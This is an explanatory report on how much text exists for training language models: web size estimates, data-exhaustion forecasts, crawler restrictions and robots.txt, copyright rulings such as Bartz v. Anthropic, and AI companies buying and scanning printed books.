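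Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data, could not afford to use the third method on all of its 1.29 billion files. It trained a program to pick out the files that seemed to need that method and used the second method on the rest. Many tables came out with missing headings or misaligned columns. In the company's tests, small models trained on the text did best when every table was removed. The team suspected this was partly because only two of the test tasks required understanding tables, so it kept the tables and cleaned up the worst ones.

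Many PDFs in public collections are also incomplete. Until March 2025, Common Crawl, the public web archive, kept only about the first megabyte of each file. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete copies also existed. The limit truncated 23% of the files, but these held 63% of the text because long documents contain most of the words. Foppiano cut the complete copies of these files at the old limit and ran two common extraction programs on them. One recovered 11.4% of the files' full text and the other 1.4%, so between 55% and 62% of the collection's text could not be extracted.

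The limit is now five times higher, but 30% of the text in the same collection is in files that would still exceed it. Shortened files can be replaced by downloading the originals again, if they still exist. Hugging Face tried this with 303 million shortened files and recovered 162 million, with a much lower success rate for files from older crawls.

### What the newly opened collections add

| Collection | Material | Tokens |
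|---|---|---|
| Harvard books (2025) | 983,004 volumes | 242 billion |
| Boston newspapers (2026) | 1.47 million pages | 16.3 billion |
| Olmo 3 academic PDFs (2025) | 101 million documents | 972 billion |
| FinePDFs (2025) | about 475 million documents | about 3 trillion |

PDFs have added far more text than libraries have. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model that took 13.6% of its main training mix from academic PDFs. Foppiano estimates that one current open pool contains about 4.3 trillion tokens of PDF text. That total combines datasets built by different teams, so it may count some documents twice.

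Token counts for scanned books can also fall as the text improves. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a cleaned version of the Harvard books that has 217 billion tokens, about 10% fewer than the original release. The new version is probably more useful for training because the cleaning removed noise and duplicates. At least 60% of the volumes in Harvard's scanned collection date from between 1820 and 1920, so a model can learn a good deal about Victorian law from them but very little about modern medicine.

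HathiTrust could add much more. NISO (2026), a standards body for libraries and publishers, reports a $5 million grant to make HathiTrust's roughly 19 million volumes more useful to researchers working with AI. Readers in the United States can open about 38% of the volumes in full. If these are as long as Harvard's books on average, they would contain about 1.8 trillion tokens, although many of them duplicate Harvard's books. The whole collection would contain about 4.7 trillion, slightly more than the open pool of PDF text. Because of copyright or privacy rules, ordinary readers can only search the other 62% for a word, not read them. Some AI companies have dealt with the same restriction by buying printed copies and scanning the books again themselves.

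## How much text the web holds and how much of it models already use

The web holds far more text than libraries do. All the world's books would come to about 21 trillion tokens, while the pages that search engines list hold roughly 500 trillion. The second figure comes from researchers at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues first estimated the usable stock in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and thoroughly revised that estimate in 2024. They estimate that the figure for the listed pages could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction.

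### Counting the pages

Outsiders can't count the pages in Google's index, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the number from how often words appear. Suppose a word appears on one in every thousand pages in a large sample of the web. If Google reports 250 million results for that word, its index should hold about 250 billion pages. They repeated this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method relies on Google's result counts, which are not very consistent. For the same search, the counts Google supplies to programs are about twice those on its website, and the estimate uses the higher ones.

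The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A byte holds roughly one English letter, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. The total is therefore

$$\frac{250 \text{ billion pages} \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes}}{4 \text{ bytes per token}} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

Villalobos and colleagues nevertheless report a median of 510 trillion. They don't explain the difference, but it probably arises because they ran a simulation that combined many random values for each quantity, and some of their ranges are lopsided. The number of pages could be almost five times higher than the central value but only two and a half times lower. A token might take up as little as 2 bytes, which would double the total, but no more than 5, which would reduce it by only a fifth. Random draws from such ranges tend to raise the result. Using the geometric midpoint of each range instead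 of the central value would give about 775 trillion, so 510 trillion is a plausible compromise. The difference is small compared with the 95% range, which runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Common Crawl has saved pages from about 75 billion distinct addresses. By the same arithmetic, those pages contain 130 trillion tokens at 7,000 bytes each.

Villalobos and colleagues used a different method to estimate how much text the whole web holds, including private messages and pages behind logins. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then assumed that the average user had produced text at the same rate in every earlier year, and added up the years. This assumption is doubtful, since someone with a dial-up connection in 1998 probably typed less than someone with a phone does now.

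| Text | Median estimate, in tokens | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including private text | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |
| Effective stock for training | about 300 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

The first three ranges are 95% intervals and the last is a 90% interval.

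### How much of the text is usable

The effective stock in the last row is the indexed web after two corrections. The first is for quality, because much web text is advertising, menus or gibberish that makes a model worse or teaches it nothing. In an experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, Marion and colleagues started with ordinary filters, which cut a sample of Common Crawl to 20% of its original size. Their best model was trained on half of what was left, or 10% of the original text. Other experiments had kept more, and Villalobos and colleagues settled on a range of 10% to 40%.

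The second correction accounts for training on the same text more than once. A model learns less from each pass than from the one before, and Villalobos and colleagues treat repeated passes as equivalent to having three to five times as much text.

The lowest values give $510 \times 0.1 \times 3 \approx 150$ trillion tokens, and the highest give $510 \times 0.4 \times 5 \approx 1{,}000$ trillion. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 510 trillion as well, Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion in their 2024 summary. The two corrections nearly cancel out, even though the first removes 60% to 90% of the text.

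Repetition adds no new knowledge, however, so the estimate without the correction for repetition is a better measure of how much human writing on the indexed web a model could learn from. That estimate is 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text, with a middle value of about 100 trillion.

Even 100 trillion may be too high. The quality range was meant for text with duplicates already removed, but the 510 trillion still includes some, such as the same news story on two pages. Search engines leave out only some of these copies. According to Educating Silicon, removing every duplicate from FineWeb, a filtered collection of English pages from Common Crawl, would shrink it from 15 trillion tokens to 3 to 4 trillion. FineWeb's makers kept many of the copies because models trained on the fully deduplicated version did worse.

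Educating Silicon also made its own estimate of all the good text on the web. It starts with FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Since about 45% of Common Crawl is in English, text of similar quality in other languages should add about 18 trillion. Common Crawl also misses many pages that Google has, and the blog's guess for these brings the total to 60 to 160 trillion. With books, court records and other sources that are harder to get, the blog puts the upper limit at 100 to 200 trillion.

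That estimate is close to the 50 to 200 trillion implied by Villalobos and colleagues, but the two are only partly independent because both rely on Common Crawl. Educating Silicon also describes its reasoning about the missing pages as extremely crude. The part that can be checked falls well within the range of 10% to 40%. English pages should make up about 58 trillion of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens, and FineWeb kept 15 trillion of those, or about a quarter.

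### When training sets would catch up

To forecast when developers will use all this text, one also needs to know how quickly training sets are growing. The computing work for a training run is about $C = 6ND$, with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. For a fixed amount of computing, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, so $N = D/20$. Substituting this into the first equation gives $C = 6D^2/20$, and therefore

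$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20C}{6}}$$

Text needs grow with the square root of computing, so a hundred times more computing calls for only ten times more text.

Villalobos and colleagues combined this formula with a projection of computing budgets. They also made a simpler projection from the historical trend, in which training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The largest in 2024 had roughly 10 trillion tokens, so at that rate the largest would have 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. Giving the two projections equal weight, they expect a training run to use the full effective stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032. Such a run would need about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, for which the formula gives 410 trillion tokens, somewhat more than 300 trillion, partly because the web should have grown by then.

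In this forecast, "full use" means that one training run processes as many tokens as the effective stock contains, and that stock includes repeated passes over the same text. A developer would reach it by training on 100 trillion tokens of distinct text three or four times. Most of the indexed web would still be outside the training set because filters had removed it.

The formula also assumes that developers want the best model for a given training budget. Many instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text, because it is cheaper to run once it has millions of users. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the recommended number. For the same training budget, the formula would have recommended a larger model and only 4.6 trillion tokens. If the largest models are overtrained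 five-fold, each run needs $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as much text, and developers would use up the stock a year earlier, in 2027. With hundred-fold overtraining, Villalobos and colleagues calculated, they would have used it up by 2025.

The forecast has already changed once. The 2022 version predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, assuming a roughly even mix of web pages and edited material such as books and papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could produce better models than edited collections, which multiplied the estimate by five. The discovery that models can train on the same text more than once without much harm multiplied it again, by two to five. A related projection was still in the news in April 2024, when *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024)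 reported that the leader of the study behind it didn't expect AI companies to feel a real shortage before the end of the decade.

The date moved by four years because researchers changed their minds about which text is useful, not because they found new text. It could move again if they change their minds again.

A simpler calculation gives a similar date. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, compares the whole indexed web, about 500 trillion tokens, with the 15 trillion in the largest training sets then known. A model with 30 times more text and 30 times more parameters would need 900 times more computing. Since computing budgets were growing fourfold each year, developers would reach that point in about five years, or around 2029. This calculation doesn't deduct poor text or allow for repetition, but the dates are close because those two corrections nearly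 cancel.

### How much the largest models have used so far

Developers of the most capable models rarely say how much text they use. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the computing work instead, and work backwards. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The formula gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20 \times 5 \times 10^{26}}{6}} \approx 41 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

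That is about 14% of the effective stock, or 41% of the 100 trillion tokens of different usable text.

The true number could be quite different. Part of the computing may have gone into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts it according to its score. If that took half the computing, the formula gives 29 trillion tokens. If xAI overtrained the model as heavily as Meta overtrained Llama 3, it gives about 130 trillion. Any of these totals could include computer code, repeated passes over the same text, and text written by other models. The calculation gives a reasonable estimate of how much text a run of this size could use, but not of how much of the web Grok 4 learned from.

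Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for the leading language models grows about five-fold each year. At that rate, the hundred-fold increase from Grok 4's level to $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP would take a little under three years. This again gives 2028, so the forecast's median date has held up well so far.

Developers' use of human text will keep growing at its recent pace only if they keep spending their extra computing on it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) still puts the stock of public text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and the growth of training sets at 2.7 times a year. It says developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. But it also expects the use of human text to grow more slowly as developers move computing into training for reasoning, which needs little of it. In that case, the stock might last well beyond 2028.

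Progress would continue for a time after developers had used the whole stock of text, because they could keep building larger models and training them on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models by as much as a hundredfold increase in computing would with unlimited text, though it would require 100 to 1,000 times more computing. They think models could keep improving this way for three to six more years, at a slowing rate, before reaching a plateau.

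### Text that search engines don't list

The deep web is the online material that search engines don't list. Most of its text is ordinary conversation on social media, in messaging apps and in email.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text social media holds from a few large platforms. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. That comes to almost 10 trillion tokens a year, or about 100 trillion over ten years. Facebook accounts for 3.6% of web traffic, so if text were proportional to traffic, all social media sites together would hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter's figures, 580 trillion from Instagram's and 140 trillion from Reddit's. Traffic is evidently a poor guide to the amount of text, and the geometric mean of the four estimates, 760 trillion, could easily be wrong by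 a factor of ten.

The estimates for single platforms are more reliable. Educating Silicon used different data from Villalobos and colleagues and estimated 140 trillion tokens for Facebook, compared with their 100 trillion, and 11 trillion for Twitter, compared with their 17 trillion.

Private messages are harder to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues start from 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps and calculate 165 trillion tokens a year, with a total of more than 1,000 trillion. They seem to have made a mistake in converting an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7 tokens, which would raise the yearly figure to about 260 trillion. Educating Silicon estimates a total of 650 trillion tokens. It includes other companies' apps, but counts each group message only once and assumes that about three years of messages survive on company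 servers. For stored email, it suggests 1,200 trillion tokens, excluding spam and extra copies, with about a third in Gmail.

These totals are larger than the indexed web, but few of the messages would teach a model anything new, because most are probably about everyday matters such as dinner plans and childcare. Some are much more valuable, such as emails in which physicists explain to each other why they don't believe a paper, a kind of judgement that never appears in journals. The messages are split between competing companies. Villalobos and colleagues say that training on them would be a grave violation of privacy, and estimate that even using all of them would delay a shortage of training text by only about a year and a half.

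Some of the deep web is public in principle. American federal courts keep more than a billion documents in a system called PACER, which Educating Silicon estimates at 2.7 trillion tokens. The courts charge 10 cents a page, so downloading everything would cost around $1 billion.

Transcribing public recordings would add less text than people might expect from their popularity. YouTube has about 14.7 billion public videos, averaging ten minutes each. Educating Silicon assumes a quarter of them contain useful speech, and transcripts of those would come to 7 trillion tokens, less than half of Llama 3's training set. TikTok would add about 5 trillion tokens, and all podcasts less than 1 trillion.

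### Two popular claims about the web

People often repeat that search engines cover only 4% to 5% of the internet. A librarian who teaches a course on judging information writes in Ask Librarian's *The Digital Delusion* that she has never found the original source. The earliest mentions she knows of date from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when people were first trying to measure the deep web. Villalobos and colleagues cite a count from 2000 that put the entire web at 2.1 billion pages. Google's index now has more than a hundred times that number, so a percentage from that period is a poor guide to how much search engines cover today.

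It is also unclear what the 4% is a percentage of. If it means text, the estimates of Villalobos and colleagues imply that search engines cover about 16% (510 trillion of 3,100 trillion tokens), though both estimates have wide ranges. If it means data of every kind, the share is far smaller than 4%. At 4 bytes per token, all the text in the indexed web would take up about 2,000 terabytes, while a 2018 report estimated that the world creates, captures or copies 33 billion terabytes of data a year, including video. Ask a Librarian suggests that the true percentage is "small, dynamic, and essentially unknowable", which is fair for the internet as a whole. But the newsletter then repeats another writer's guess, no better founded than the figure it criticises, that AI models learn from a hundred-billionth of the internet.

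Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company released in 2025, was probably trained on between 29 and 130 trillion tokens. The indexed web holds 510 trillion, and some 3,000 trillion are online altogether. Many printed books and newspapers are not online at all. Musk's claim in January 2025, before Grok 4's release, that AI companies had already used up human data for training is therefore wrong by a wide margin if it means everything people have written.

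Musk's claim is easier to defend if it is limited to the text that is easiest to collect, which may well have been nearly used up when he spoke. Llama 3's training set and FineWeb both have about 15 trillion tokens, so by 2024 developers were already working with roughly as much text as Common Crawl could supply in good English. To get more, they had to crawl pages that Common Crawl had missed, use other languages, or accept lower quality.

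### Which languages the text is in

About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. A 2023 industry report put English's share of the web at 58.8%, while the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet put it at around 20%. Villalobos and colleagues say Google and Common Crawl may both favour English-speaking or Western countries. If the 20% figure is right, and Google and Common Crawl have missed much of what people write in other languages, the total amount of text on the web could be up to 2.25 times as large, or about 1,150 trillion tokens. Most of the missing text would be outside the collections that developers normally start from.

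Educating Silicon estimates that Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, holds 38 trillion tokens, twice its estimate for all the good non-English text in Common Crawl. The Weibo figure assumes that posts there are about six times as long as tweets, which may overstate the total. Twitter's published average was about 6 words, but the tweets in the author's own feed averaged 32.

Comparing languages by tokens can also mislead. GPT-4's tokenizer splits a sample of modern Chinese poetry into about 50% more tokens than another company's tokenizer does. A language can therefore seem to have more text than it does because a tokenizer breaks its words into smaller pieces.

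The large amount of text on the web is little help to speakers of a language with few pages. A language that accounts for one page in a thousand would have about 500 billion tokens on the indexed web, of which perhaps 100 billion would be good enough for training. That is less than half of what Harvard's scanned books contain. A model can still answer questions in such a language by drawing on what it learned from English, but it won't learn much about things that only speakers of that language write about.

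### How quickly people add new text

New pages appear constantly, yet Google's index doesn't seem to have grown over the past decade. Villalobos and colleagues found this surprising, because the number of internet users rises every year and Wikipedia's page count grows by about 2.6% a year. Google may be keeping its index at a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages. New pages may also be replacing old ones that disappear. Studies of broken links mostly find that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year. At a constant rate of 10%, only about 35% of today's links would still work after ten years. Some of the pages behind the broken links will have moved, but others will be gone unless an archive such as Common Crawl saved a copy.

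Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock of text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Even the highest rate is far below the growth of training sets. Paying people to write more would not close the gap. They calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is about as much text as Common Crawl already holds, and most of the new text would presumably be poor.

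The growth estimate assumes that people will keep writing in public about as much as they do now, and chatbots could change that. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, a single answer can help thousands of later readers, and any crawler with access can copy it. A programmer who asks a chatbot the same question may get help sooner, but the exchange stays in a private log. If the chatbot is wrong and the programmer works out the solution alone, nobody else learns it. This shift would barely affect the world's token count, because such sites hold only a small part of the web's text. The main loss would be information about new software, which older pages can't cover.

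## What crawlers can reach and what AI companies may collect

A web page may never enter a training set because crawlers can't reach it or its owner refuses to let AI companies collect it. These refusals have become much more common since 2023. Courts in several countries are deciding what kinds of copying are legal, and some companies have started buying printed books in bulk.

### How a crawler works

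A crawler starts with a list of web addresses. It takes the first one and looks on that site for a small file called robots.txt, in which the owner asks crawlers to leave certain pages alone. If the file allows it, the crawler requests the page, saves what comes back, adds any new links to its list and moves on to the next address. A short robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
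Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /calendar/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training text, to stay off the whole site. In the last two, the owner asks all other crawlers to skip the calendar, where they could follow links to the next month forever. The convention dates from 1994. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is not legally enforceable, although all the major search engines follow it.

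A crawler finds pages by following links, so it usually misses records that appear only after someone fills in a search form. It can't read anything behind a login unless it has an account, and a paywall may give it only the first paragraph of an article. Some pages arrive almost empty, and a script in the reader's browser then loads the text. A crawler can run the script, but this takes far more computing than saving a plain page. Many sites limit how quickly a visitor can request pages. At one page a second, copying a site with 10 million pages would take about 116 days.

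Other pages disappear before a crawler gets to them. If 2% to 16% of links stop working each year, half of today's links will have stopped working in four to 34 years.

Even the largest crawls therefore cover only part of the web. Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl captured 2.16 billion pages, according to *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* by KXCO, which sells private AI systems. That is less than 1% of the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. Common Crawl's whole archive holds more than 300 billion captures, but many are repeat copies. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, quotes figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that Google's crawler reached 11.6% of unique web pages in 2025 and GPTBot reached 3.6%.

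### How many sites refuse AI crawlers

The main evidence on refusals comes from Longpre and colleagues in the Data Provenance Initiative. They studied three open training sets built from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They picked the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each set, about 3,950 distinct sites, and drew another 10,000 at random from the sites that appear in all three. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

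Longpre and colleagues counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive. Sites restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for AI crawling, which let site owners block it without disappearing from search results. News sites changed most, going from 3% of their tokens restricted to nearly 45% in a year.

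Terms of service are stricter still. In C4, 45% of the tokens come from sites whose terms restrict crawling. These terms often contradict the same site's robots.txt file. Most crawlers ignore the terms, although a site's owner might be able to enforce them in court.

The robots.txt figures overstate what any single company lost, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one crawler. Among the largest sites in C4, owners closed 25.9% of tokens to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic, 4.1% to Meta and 13.3% to Common Crawl, which is the relevant figure for developers who rely on Common Crawl. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove the pages it has already copied. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and KXCO reports that Common Crawl cannot edit archive files it has already published.

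Even very widespread refusals would have a modest effect on the total supply of text. Training sets have been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, if sites closed off 45% of the usable text on the web and every developer respected this, training sets would reach the size of the remaining stock only about eight months sooner than they would have reached the size of the full stock. The kind of text lost matters more than the amount. For example, older text cannot replace news sites' reports of this week's events.

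Refusals have continued to spread since the study ended. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular websites fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's crawler, while 4.0% blocked Google's ordinary search crawler. These are shares of sites, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier shares of tokens.

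Reputable news sites are more likely to block AI crawlers than misinformation sites are. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 sites known for misinformation. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer who follows every robots.txt file will therefore collect news with a higher share of misinformation sites than the web contains. Whether a model trained on that news would be less accurate depends on how the developer filters the pages, which the study did not test.

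Not every crawler follows these requests. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues, who found that crawlers obey stricter instructions less often. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that the search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had refused its crawler. To do this, Perplexity used undeclared crawler names and switched between networks, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger replacement for robots.txt.

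### Blocking crawlers and charging them

To stop crawlers that ignore a request to stay away, a site owner has to block their connections. Cloudflare can do this for more than 20% of the web, because requests to those sites pass through its network first. In July 2025 the company began blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes later controls that let owners accept crawlers for search while blocking those that gather training text or act for a user.

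Cloudflare also introduced a scheme called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page, the site can send back a price and the web's standard code for "payment required" instead of the text. The crawler's operator can pay or go without the page. This could suit small sites that have no staff to negotiate contracts. But the network can charge only the crawlers it recognises, so an operator can avoid paying by disguising its crawler.

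Training has probably become a larger part of web crawling, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Using Cloudflare's figures, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. An earlier Cloudflare post, *The crawl-to-click gap*, says that training already made up nearly 80% of AI bot activity in 2025. That share is higher probably because its total leaves out ordinary search engines. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* found that Cloudflare also relabelled its figures twice in three months as it changed how it classifies crawlers, though crawling for mixed purposes kept falling under each version.

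### What American courts have decided

In the United States, AI companies that copy copyrighted text without permission usually rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the work's market.

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, applied these factors in Bartz v. Anthropic, a case three authors brought against the company behind Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find another way to get books. His team bought millions of printed copies, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic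 put all the files in a permanent library and chose some of them for training.

Judge William Alsup treated these steps separately, so a company can be liable for how it obtained a book even if training on it is fair use. He called training on the books "exceedingly transformative" and found it to be fair use. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic owned and the company did not share the scans. But he ruled that Anthropic had no right to build its library from pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training.

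Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* that the deal covers almost 500,000 books at about $3,000 each before fees and costs. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files covered by the deal. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* adds that some authors and publishers opted out and are suing separately. No appeals court will now review Alsup's decision, so other judges don't have to follow it.

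Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta, but on narrower grounds. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), he accepted fair use on the evidence before him. He warned, however, that AI output could flood the market for the original works, and that authors who proved this might win.

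The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS, a start-up that wanted to compete with the legal research service Westlaw, trained a search tool on about 25,000 memos that drew on Westlaw's short summaries of points of law. In September 2026, the Third Circuit held in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS that this was not fair use. The tool served much the same purpose as Westlaw, and ROSS could have trained it on the court opinions, which are free. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* points out that the tool only returned existing passages. The court expressly left open whether the same reasoning applies to models that write new text.

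The ruling could still matter for chatbots because the court counted the loss of possible licence fees for training data as harm to the owner's market. On that reasoning, every licence a publisher sells makes it easier to argue that unpaid copying takes away a sale. The argument is partly circular, because companies have less reason to buy licences if the law lets them copy for free. But it gives publishers a good reason to sign deals even when the fees are small.

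Other cases are still in progress, including one by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. In July 2026, Hachette, Cengage, Elsevier and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google over using books to train its Gemini models. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports the plaintiffs' claim that publishers gave Google permission to use books for limited services such as Google Books, but never for training a commercial AI. If the plaintiffs win, Google might own one of the largest collections of scanned books in the world but be unable to train on many of them.

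### The European opt-out

The European Union has a specific rule instead of a general defence. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it by computer. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for online material they can do this in a form that software can read. A refusal in robots.txt may therefore have legal force in Europe that it lacks elsewhere.

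The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training material. According to KXCO, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, but models on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply. The opt-out works best for owners who know about it and control the site where their work appears. If someone copies an author's essay onto a forum, for example, the author can't edit the forum's robots.txt file.

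The exception may also be narrower than developers would like. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, holding that the exception does not cover a model that memorises song lyrics and reproduces them. The ruling is not final. In Britain, Getty Images sued the maker of an image generator, but the High Court never decided whether training infringes copyright because Getty couldn't prove that the training took place in the country. The British government had favoured allowing training unless copyright owners opted out, but it dropped that position in March 2026 and has not chosen another.

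### Licences and used books

Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty by paying for text. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most negotiated one at a time. Platforms that host other people's writing have also sold access to it. In February 2024, Reddit agreed to supply Google with its users' posts for a reported $60 million a year. Some news sites now block all the popular AI crawlers except the one from a company that pays them.

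Licensing books is slower, because a company has to find and persuade many owners. Oli Huggins, an executive at the technical publisher Packt, has said that AI companies offer only about $10 a book for permanent training rights, which he considers economically unattractive. At that price, licensing the 40 million books Google has scanned would cost $400 million, which the largest AI companies could easily afford. But many owners would refuse, and others would be impossible to trace.

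Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a book, scan it and train on it without asking the author, who earns nothing if the copy is second-hand. Turvey's team contacted major publishers about licences in 2024, but let the talks lapse and bought print copies instead. The plan was meant to be secret. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report on an internal document that described it as an effort to "destructively scan all the books in the world".

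In the summer of 2026, booksellers began to suspect that other companies were doing the same. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported in July that ISBNdb, a book database company, was advertising bulk purchases of printed books for AI training. Nine days later ISBNdb withdrew the offer. It said in a notice to 404 Media readers on its site that the page had been a test of market interest and that the company had never bought, scanned or sold a book.

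Pieter de Vries, a Dutch dealer in old books, received an email from someone who claimed to represent a company called 2077AI. The sender asked for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, to be shipped to China, according to Sataua (2026) in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*. De Vries thought the email was spam. It didn't mention AI, and 2077AI did not answer questions about the request.

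Better evidence came from a bookseller who received an order for about 1,000 books in July and hid a tracking device in one of them. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) followed the shipment from California through Wisconsin to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas, where employees said their work was cutting the bindings off books and scanning them. Amazon confirmed that it buys books to improve its products, but *Amazon anklagas* (Dagens PS) notes that it did not confirm using the scans to train AI models. The shipment therefore shows that Amazon is scanning books on a large scale, but the claim that it does so to train AI rests on Maiberg's reporting.

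AI companies want printed books because much of their text isn't online, and anything printed before 2022 is almost certainly free of chatbot writing. Readers lose little when a company destroys a common paperback after scanning it. But if the book is one of the last copies of a local history, the public could lose all access to it, since the scan stays in the company's private library. Anthropic told Sataua that none of its programmes buy or destroy rare or antiquarian books. However, a book can be scarce without being valuable, and a buyer ordering thousands of books might not notice that one is scarce.

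The law gives companies little reason to share their book scans. Alsup approved Anthropic's scans partly because the company kept them to itself. If it had given copies to a university or a smaller developer, that part of its defence would have been much weaker. Several companies may therefore buy and destroy copies of the same book, each to make a scan for its own use.

### The costs of an open web and a closed one

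Site owners have practical reasons to keep AI crawlers out, including the cost of the computers that answer each request. According to Cloudflare data reported by PPC Land, bots made 57.4% of web page requests in one week of June 2026. Most of those bots may not have been collecting text for AI, but each request still uses capacity.

Search engines used to send visitors to the sites they crawled. AI companies send far fewer. In July 2025, Cloudflare counted 38,000 pages crawled by Anthropic for every visitor it sent back, compared with about 1,091 for OpenAI and 195 for Perplexity. Weiss and colleagues say that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. Cloudflare sells tools to block and charge crawlers, so it has an interest in such numbers. The fall in traffic doesn't prove that training crawlers drove readers away, because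 people who get an answer from a chatbot or at the top of a search page have less reason to visit the source, whether or not the model trained on it.

Blocking training crawlers will not bring those readers back. By Cloudflare's count, Google provides about 88% of the visits that reach sites from elsewhere, and it uses the same crawler for search and for some of its AI services. Cloudflare, quoted in Search Engine Journal, complains that sites can't stop Googlebot from collecting their pages for AI training without risking their place in search results. Weiss and colleagues estimate that this gives Google access to about twice as much information as other leading AI companies have. Widespread blocking may therefore favour Google, because site owners depend on it most for visits.

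Blocking crawlers also affects people who have nothing to do with commercial AI. A site that blocks Common Crawl to keep its pages out of chatbots also shuts out linguists and historians who use Common Crawl's archive. Owners can name individual crawlers in robots.txt, but they can't let a crawler copy pages for research and forbid the use of those copies for training. By April 2024, owners of C4's largest sites had blocked the Internet Archive from only 3.2% of the tokens on those sites. But if one of the sites that block it shuts down, the Internet Archive may have no recent copy.

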